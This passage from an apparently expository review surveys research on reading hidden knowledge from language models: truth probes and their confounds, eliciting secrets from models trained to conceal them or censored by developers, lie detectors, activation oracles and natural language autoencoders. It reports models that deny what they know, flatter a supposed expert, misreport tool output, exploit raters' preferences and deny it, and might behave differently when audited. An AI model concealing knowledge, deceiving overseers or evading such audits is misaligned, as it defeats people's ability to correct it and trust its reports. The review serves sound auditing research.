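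It is also unclear whether an internal score measures truth or only a strong association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that text often links to him. It reports that, for Llama 3 8B, detectors separated such errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association. A probe can sometimes overcome a strong association, as in the Volvo example, where it ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", but that example doesn't show how often a probe can do so for new subjects.

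These studies make it likely that small open models hold some facts that the usual output scores miss. The 40% figure probably overstates how much of this knowledge can be detected only with access to activations. Gekhman and colleagues avoided larger models because of the cost, so their result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Facts that need the right context

A hidden fact may be one that the model can't recall from the question it received. Calderon and colleagues, who separated stored facts from recalled ones in WikiProfile, suggest that this is true of some apparently hidden knowledge and that the right prompt could bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of K averages over different wordings, but they used only one wording per question to save computation. They also asked for the answer alone, without any thinking. An answer that never appeared in their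 1,000 samples might therefore have appeared under a different prompt.

The later experiments by Gekhman and colleagues support this explanation. Thinking brought out answers that models almost never gave without it, and some of the questions were about the same four relations. On those questions, even meaningless filler text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46% to 55%. Thinking helped weaker models more, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those models have more hidden knowledge.

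These were different models from the three in the original study, so the results don't show that thinking would recover the same missing answers. A direct test would be to return to the 9% of questions on which the probe ranked a missing answer first and ask the original three models again, with new wordings, related facts and time to think. If most of the missing answers appeared, better questioning could replace much of the work of reading activations; otherwise, the case for probes would be stronger.

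Until someone runs that test, a user who suspects that a model has stored a fact it doesn't produce can take candidate answers from another source, such as a list of record labels, and ask the model to judge each one. This approach has limits. In the Volvo example, Gemma's judgements raised "Volvo Buses" from an answer the model never gave to a tie for first place, but couldn't separate it from "BMW Group".

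## Can a probe read truth from a model's activations?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" on questions whose answers they already had, and tested it on questions of the same kinds. A probe would be more useful if it also worked on subjects where nobody has marked the answers. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to detect, which could be truth or just something that correlated with truth in the training examples.

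### Building a probe

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows a typical procedure. The researchers started with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through the model and recorded its activations at the final full stop, where the model can combine information from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement at each of 32 layers. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

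The probes were linear and used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations, z, into the probability that a statement is true, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights to give true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities.

Difference of means is a simpler method that needs no gradual adjustment. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the coefficients (2, −1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, and one with activations (1.5, 2) scores 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, so the probe rates the first as more likely to be true. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computed coefficients this way from only 50 labeled examples.

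A probe's coefficients define a direction in a space with one dimension for each number in the activations. A truth direction would be one along which true statements lie further than false ones, whatever their topic or wording. Every successful probe finds a direction that works on its own test statements. To see whether two probes have found the same direction, researchers apply each probe to the other's statements or measure the angle between the directions. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

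### Cues in the wording

A probe may score well on new statements of the same kind only because their wording reveals which ones are true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training classifiers on the letters and words of the statements alone, without a language model. On most sets of statements, these classifiers did little better than chance. But on statements comparing two numbers, they were right 97 to 99% of the time. A statement that one number is larger than another is probably true if the first number is large. A probe's high score on such a set therefore shows almost nothing about what the model knows.

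Testing a probe on a different kind of statement from those it was trained on removes most of these cues. Garg looked at probes, published in 2023, that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier was right on 49% of the translations, while the probes for Llama 2 13B and 70B were right on 97%. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 94% of the possible improvement over wording alone.

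These probes were trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements were right 7% of the time for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. A probe needs training examples in which a misleading cue sometimes doesn't match the truth.

Early truth probes also failed on negated statements, a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Poulis and colleagues later traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked true negated statements below false ones, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together would produce this ranking, because "The city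 of Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia don't belong together. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe also ranked negated statements correctly.

### The quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a probe could still read the truth when a model's answers were wrong. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight open models, with up to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular error when it contained the name Bob. For addition, the error was accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high, so the model should reject 37 + 15 = 62 for Alice and accept it for Bob.

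The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer are the same, and then applied them to Bob's. On Bob's prompts, a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would classify 62 as true, while one that had learned to detect truth would classify it as false.

The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of that gap (calculated from unrounded scores). It used logistic regression on pairs of activations, one recorded with each possible answer added to the question. It recovered from 40% of the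 gap on science questions to 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the probe on the best layer.

This was encouraging evidence that a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. But every model still had to answer Alice correctly, so training encouraged it to keep the correct answer available. A model whose training never requires correct answers on some subject might not represent them in a form that a probe can read as easily.

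### Harder tasks and other kinds of truth

Poulis and colleagues made their statements harder in steps, from single facts to negations and pairs of facts, then to counts over a list, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". They also used arithmetic with one, two or three operations. The table shows how well probes on one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B generalized.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
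| --- | --- | --- |
| Sums with one operation | Single facts, negations and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

The first row is impressive, since arithmetic and geography share hardly any vocabulary. The failures are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't check whether the model could do the harder tasks. An 8-billion-weight model may not have worked out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the full stop, in which case a probe would have no verdict to read. That can't fully explain the failures on counts, because a probe trained on five-city counts did find a signal there.

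Asking the model to judge the statement also changed the directions. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the probes for simple facts pointed almost at right angles to those trained without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when applied to prompts that included it. A probe trained on bare statements therefore may not work on the answers a model gives in conversation.

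In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements of five kinds: truths by definition, facts about the world, logical truths, truths within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical truths. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

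The same probes failed on sycophantic answers. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. The probes distinguished cases where the model switched to the expert's answer from cases where it kept its own with an AUROC of about 0.55. Post-training seems to contribute to this failure. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70B base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

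A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including sycophantic answers, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one or a few. The combined probe supports the first half of this claim, but it was trained on examples from every domain in its test, so its success doesn't show that a general probe would work in a domain it wasn't trained on.

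They also found that the ordinary angle between two probes poorly predicts whether they will transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary explained 98%. The right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured are therefore weaker evidence of different truth directions than their direct tests of transfer are.

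### Typos and unusual word order

When a probe fails on new text, the fault may lie in the probe or in the activations. To distinguish between these causes, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each altered version of the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reordered words in the style of Yoda from Star Wars ("In France, the city of Paris is"). If a newly trained probe still does badly, the activations must separate true from false statements less clearly, at least in a way that this kind of probe can use.

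Perplexity was used to measure how unusual the altered text was. It is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Across ten models and four sets of statements, probes generally did worse as perplexity rose. They also did worse on translated statements, although translation hardly raised perplexity. Probes trained on negated statements did no worse on negation, so the earlier failures on negation seem to have come from the probes.

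Larger models did not lose less of the separation. On a scale where 0 means no loss, Gemma 3 4B scored −0.07 and Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, scored −1.53. The separation also faded about as quickly on questions that a model answered correctly in their normal form. Some of the loss may occur because heavy typos can obscure a sentence's meaning and machine translation can change it. Even so, a probe trained on tidy encyclopedia sentences is likely to do worse on messy text.

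### A probe meant to generalise

A probe trained on correct and wrong answers can learn to detect a misleading cue instead of correctness. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for instance, it can learn to detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to tell whether that word, rather than the answer, was right.

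| Answer to the Boardwalk question | Word added | Is the word right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oasis | True | Yes |
| Oasis | False | No |
| Blur | True | No |
| Blur | False | Yes |

Each answer now appears equally often with each label, so its length or style can't predict the label. The added word alone can't predict it either. The team trained probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them without further training on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, the second of which covers many obscure subjects.

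| Model | Test set | AUROC with added word | AUROC with ordinary labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new labels helped in five of the six tests, though an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 is still low. On TriviaQA, ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if those labels let probes exploit cues specific to that dataset. But the two methods also read activations at different words, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

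Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks usually beat linear probes, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels may exaggerate this advantage, because whether the added word is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer's correctness. A neural network can combine the two itself, while a linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already combined them.

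### Correct, or just convincing to the model?

Models usually rate their correct answers as correct, and are more likely to rate their wrong answers as incorrect. A probe trained to detect correctness may therefore learn to detect the model's own judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14. The right answer is 196, but when asked whether its answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. A probe for correctness should give this answer a low score, while a probe for the model's judgement should give it a high one.

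The control is to test the probe only on answers whose correctness conflicts with the model's judgement. Lu sampled answers to mathematics problems and film questions from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He kept wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and right answers that it confidently rejected. He then applied difference-of-means probes trained to separate right from wrong answers in one subject to the conflicting answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking them in that order.

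Lu next tried to cancel out the effect of the model's judgement. He subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, separately for answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, then averaged the two differences. The resulting direction still failed to carry over, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.17 to 0.44. A direction built the same way for the model's judgement carried over every time, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93.

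These results are a reason to doubt that successful transfer proves a probe detects truth. They don't show how often probes fail in ordinary use, because Lu deliberately selected the conflicts. He also tested only probes based on averages. The logistic regression probe that Gekhman and colleagues used ranked answers better than the model's stated judgement did, so it must have detected information beyond that judgement.

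### Questions that are hard for every model

Suppose a probe reads Llama's activations for a question about an obscure bassist and correctly predicts that Llama will get it wrong. The probe may have detected that Llama failed to recall the answer, or only that the question is about someone obscure. In the second case, a probe could make the same prediction from another model's activations.

Ashuach and colleagues used this as a control in the experiment described earlier, in which they tried to predict which questions one model would answer correctly, using another model's activations. Across all factual questions, another model's activations worked about as well as a model's own for two of the three models tested. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's successes would therefore be right about Llama's roughly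 80% of the time without any information about Llama.

That probe would be wrong on all of the remaining 20%, so the team tested on those questions separately. They didn't retrain the probes on them, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. For most models, the modest advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions appeared only in this test, and it grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards. That fits the idea that the model is retrieving something from its own weights. Without this control, a probe that predicts errors may only be detecting difficult questions.

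### Truth, or the answer the rules require?

If a probe is trained only on situations in which the model should tell the truth, its training data doesn't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed that this can be badly misleading, using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report the number correctly to an ally and report the other number to a rival.

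| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret number | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the rules require | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the two rows are always the same, so a probe for the secret number and a probe for the required answer have the same training data and therefore the same coefficients. With rivals, the rows are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the secret number must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

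Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong number every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 for the secret number in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. But the number was clearly still readable, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so its advantage may not come entirely from the mix of conversations.

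The control is to include examples in which the truth and the required answer differ. The experiments with quirky models needed the same control, and Bob's prompts provided such examples in the test but not in training. Including them in training is harder in practice, because it requires examples of a model giving false answers, along with the correct answers.

Training a new probe for each situation can also create false alarms. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. Probes trained separately for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 in conversations with rivals, so some wordings appeared to have hidden the number. A single probe, trained once on another wording and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all of them.

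Since the prompt states the secret number, the successful probes may have read a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was not just reading a word from the prompt. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in that version, so the most striking result applies only to numbers stated in the prompt.

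### What a probe result supports

A good score on held-out statements is evidence only that this model's activations at this layer separate true from false for statements and prompts of this kind. To conclude that the model contributes to the score, researchers must also show that the statements' wording alone can't explain it. To conclude that the probe reads truth, they must also show that it scores well when truth conflicts with the model's own judgement and with the answer its instructions call for. A bad score supports even less, since a differently trained probe may succeed on the same activations.

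To test whether the model also uses the information, researchers can add a probe's direction to the activations and see whether the model's answers change. When Ying and colleagues did this, their most general truth direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while directions specific to one domain improved it. Jayabahu's mixed probe read the secret number perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma, but adding its direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths he tested.

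A probe can be useful even if these deeper questions remain open, as long as someone has measured its errors on similar material. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models, including fine-tuned ones. Its AUROC on new statements was 0.94 to 1.00. At a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements, the probe accepted about half of the true ones in a typical model. Given 900 true statements and 100 false ones, such a probe would accept about 450 true statements and one false one. At a threshold that accepted 5% of false statements, it would accept about 684 true statements and five false ones. This would be a good way to find some reliable statements in a large collection, but it would miss hundreds of true ones.

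For the Boardwalk question, a high probe score for "Oasis" and a low one for "Blur" would be a reason to check Oasis first. That reason is stronger if the same probe, at the same layer and with the same prompt, has usually been right about other bands' first gigs, especially when the model ranked the wrong band higher.

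## Can a model that hides what it knows be brought to tell it?

Suppose a model answers "Blur" to every version of the Boardwalk question, and an auditor suspects that it is concealing "Oasis". If a new technique gets the model to say "Oasis", the technique worked. If it still says "Blur", either the technique failed or the model never stored the fact. To measure how often a technique works, researchers therefore need models they already know are hiding something. The quirky models described earlier gave false answers on cue, but nobody had trained them to deny knowing the correct answers. Later researchers trained models to keep secrets, or used models whose developers had trained them to censor certain subjects.

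### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says the word, even if the user guesses it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Asking for the word outright never revealed it, and craftier requests did so about 2% of the time. Another model shown the hints guessed the word 55% of the time, but models would rarely give hints about a real secret.

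A follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two more secrets. One model obeys an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what it means. Others give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that depend on those secrets, such as questions whose right answer differs for men and women. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt.

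A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one technique. Its prompt specified what sort of secret to look for. When the exchange included a direct request for the secret, the best techniques gave the secret-keeping model the opening of either its own reply or the user's next message and had it continue the text. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The techniques were much less effective for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word.

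Techniques that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to see which words score highest there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can often label. Both work less well when the auditor asks for the secret directly, because the model can refuse without using the secret, which may then be absent from the activations.

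These techniques looked far better in an earlier draft of the study, which trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to their secrets. That training left unusually obvious traces in the activations, so implanted secrets can be easier to find than secrets a model acquires in ordinary training. The researchers reduced the traces by adding ten times as much unrelated chat, but this may not have removed the whole difference.

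### Models that censor

Open models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. Sometimes they answer the same questions correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compares elicitation techniques on these models, which no researcher had trained to deceive.

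The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune the techniques and 90 to test them. A refusal scored halfway between a false answer and a true one, so the selection favoured questions that produce falsehoods. For the reference facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, and split them into single claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that another model judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about why Liu Xiaobo was in detention in late 2008, the facts include his part in drafting Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms.

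Two Qwen3 models answered each question ten times under each technique, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response stated, contradicted or left out each fact. A fact counts as recovered if more of the ten responses stated it than contradicted it. A response counts as false if it contradicted at least one fact. All figures are percentages.

| Technique | 32B: facts recovered | 32B: false responses | 8B: facts recovered | 8B: false responses |
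| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.8 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 45.4 |
| Instruction to be honest or accurate | 76.1 | 35.2 | 26.9 | 36.2 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 32.9 | 73.2 | 37.0 |
| Pushing activations towards truthfulness | 84.9 | 24.8 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Plain text completion | 85.1 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 |
| Removing the tendency to refuse | 85.7 | 23.4 | 42.5 | 57.8 |
| Worked examples | 85.9 | 20.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
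| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 3.9 | 97.8 | 3.9 |

In plain text completion, the model continues a document instead of replying in a chat. The worked examples were 16 questions from TruthfulQA with correct answers that the model had written. Honesty fine-tuning used conversations in which the model says truthfully whether its previous answer was honest. None of this material concerned the censored subjects, so it can't have taught the models the facts they later stated. The 8B model must therefore have stored many facts that it withheld or contradicted in its ordinary answers.

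A model that refuses less often does not necessarily answer more truthfully. Removing the 8B model's tendency to refuse cut its refusals from 18% of responses to 1%, but the share of false responses rose from 45% to 58%. No technique eliminated falsehoods in either model. The false-response figures don't count invented claims unless they contradict a reference fact. A separate score for overall accuracy does penalise such claims, and it still rose from 43 to 66 out of 100 when the 32B model was given worked examples.

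Some of the techniques seem to work by disrupting the habit of censoring, not by encouraging honesty. Examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also made the 32B model noticeably more honest. So did fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions and answers, but fine-tuning on the same instructions with answers written by DeepSeek did not.

How well a technique worked on trained secrets was a poor guide to how well it worked against censorship. Making the model continue the user's message was one of the best techniques for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but it reduced the facts recovered from the 32B model to 53.6%. Examples of other secrets being revealed did little against trained secrets, but worked examples were among the best techniques against censorship.

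The team also tried plain text completion and worked examples on three much larger models. The table gives the percentage of facts recovered.

| Model | No technique | Plain text completion | Worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

Text completion cut DeepSeek-R1's share of false responses from 38% to 6% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 44% to 14%. Worked examples cut Qwen3.5-397B's share only to 31%. Being larger evidently didn't make these models better at withholding stored information.

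### Detecting a lie without obtaining the truth

A lie detector estimates whether a model's answer is false, without changing the answer. Casademunt and colleagues tested several detectors on the two smaller models' ordinary responses, excluding those that were partly right and partly wrong. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful responses a detector flags and the share of truthful ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

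| Detector | 32B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The 32B model judged its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did when the prompt presented them as another model's. It flagged 81% of its untruthful responses and 8% of its truthful ones. The 8B model did worse than chance when asked about its own last answer, reporting errors more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. An auditor should therefore ask the model to judge an answer in a separate conversation, without saying who wrote it.

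Probes take less compute because the model doesn't have to write anything more. The probe nearly matched self-judgement on the 8B model, but on the 32B model it flagged 43% of truthful responses. The researchers had trained it on pairs in which the same true sentence followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. It did better on the test than on responses to the ten tuning questions, where its AUROC was only about 0.55 for both models. Leaving out mixed responses may explain part of the improvement, but someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

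The same team first checked its method by reproducing an earlier probe for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies in role-play scenarios with an AUROC of 0.963. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive role-play replies. False alarms might be more common among honest replies in tense scenarios, because the 1% rate was measured on everyday requests. How much they matter depends on how rare lies are. Similar probes for the two Qwen models scored about 0.8 on the same role-play test and 0.53 to 0.61 on TruthfulQA. A high score for detecting lies told in character is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect false statements in general.

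### Training a model to describe activations

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered whether a property such as positive sentiment was present, and in the rest it predicted nearby words.

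The oracles were not trained on activations from secret-keeping models, but they still recovered some secrets. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique based on activations, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They were worse at recovering facts about invented people that researchers had trained into a model. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, oracles for open models correctly answered questions such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, while the models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of low confidence.

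Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at revealing what that model hides. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside this last group of oracles, so the information had reached them but they had learned not to report it. An auditor would do better to train the oracle before anyone fine-tunes the model, or on a clean copy.

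*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which, unlike oracles, don't need training questions with known answers. One model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to a close reconstruction.

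Anthropic used the method to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported its tools' output. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The method's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and had relied on that figure, and a separate analysis of its activations supported this. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

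Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them.

### When the description is invented

The explanations contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations contradicted the text the model had been reading or had no support in it. For a sentence stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different invented names. Some of the unsupported claims might correctly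 describe the model's own thoughts, which the text can't confirm. The explanations were still informative, since a judge who saw only the explanation could answer questions about the text, such as its topic, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal permits such errors because an explanation can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the first model always writes "Blur" when the activation represents Oasis, and "Oasis" when it represents Blur, the second model can learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but swapped names would survive both changes. *On the Monitorability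 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder whose explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, even though simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The describing model may also add knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such models often do this. If an activation represents only the Boardwalk club, a describer that has learned about the first Oasis gig might mention Oasis, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the audited model knew the answer. Unlike tests with ordinary facts, tests with implanted secrets largely avoid this problem, because a describer trained on the original model has never learned the secret.

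Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes instead of details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

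The same researchers tested whether explanations bring out information that a model can't readily report. Qwen3-8B judged a book's date of writing and a writer's native language more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the text. This held for nearly all 32 wordings they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which left less for explanations to add. In another test, a broken tool made an office task impossible, and Qwen3-8B made up a result. Explanations of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the activations contained information that the result was made up. The results varied too much between training runs for the team to use this test to compare versions of the method.

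### A second persona

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights that stay switched off while the model answers, so they can't change the answer. An auditor then switches them on, and the model reviews its answer in the role of an honest second persona.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits invented preferences of its raters, such as a liking for country populations in brackets, and denies doing so. The second persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a preference and passed 95.3% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Without the added weights, the model never admitted exploiting a preference. But an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned the invented preferences, reached 72% accuracy just by reading the answers, so the gain from access to the model's own knowledge is better measured from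 72% than from zero. Some reviews also named the specific invented preference, which is stronger evidence of such access because none of the persona's training examples mentioned those preferences.

Without specific training, the persona was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics, the failure most relevant to factual questions. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case the persona would have no known falsehood to report. The persona's verdicts could also contradict its reviews. In some, it accurately described how the answer had exploited a preference, then argued that this was legitimate and passed the answer. The persona was also trained on reviews written by another model, so it may partly imitate an outside reviewer instead of reporting what it has access to.

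### How close is this to deliberate deception?

A model that deceives on purpose would choose when to hide a fact, and might change its behaviour if it recognised an audit. The secret-keeping models don't do this. They learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that develop over longer training to be more spread out in the activations and harder to find. Censored models are a more realistic test, since their censorship comes from the developers' own training and covers many related facts. But it is also a fixed response to certain subjects, and it seems to depend partly on the chat format, which would explain why plain text completion gets round it so often.

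It is also unclear whether a censored model knows that its answer is false when giving it. The 32B model could recognise most of its falsehoods afterwards, which is consistent with deliberate concealment, but also with a model that has stored both an official and a critical account and produces whichever the context makes more likely. Someone who only wants the facts can use the same techniques in either case. The difference matters for judging whether a model will deceive its overseers, because a technique that only changes the context may not work on a model that keeps track of what it is hiding.

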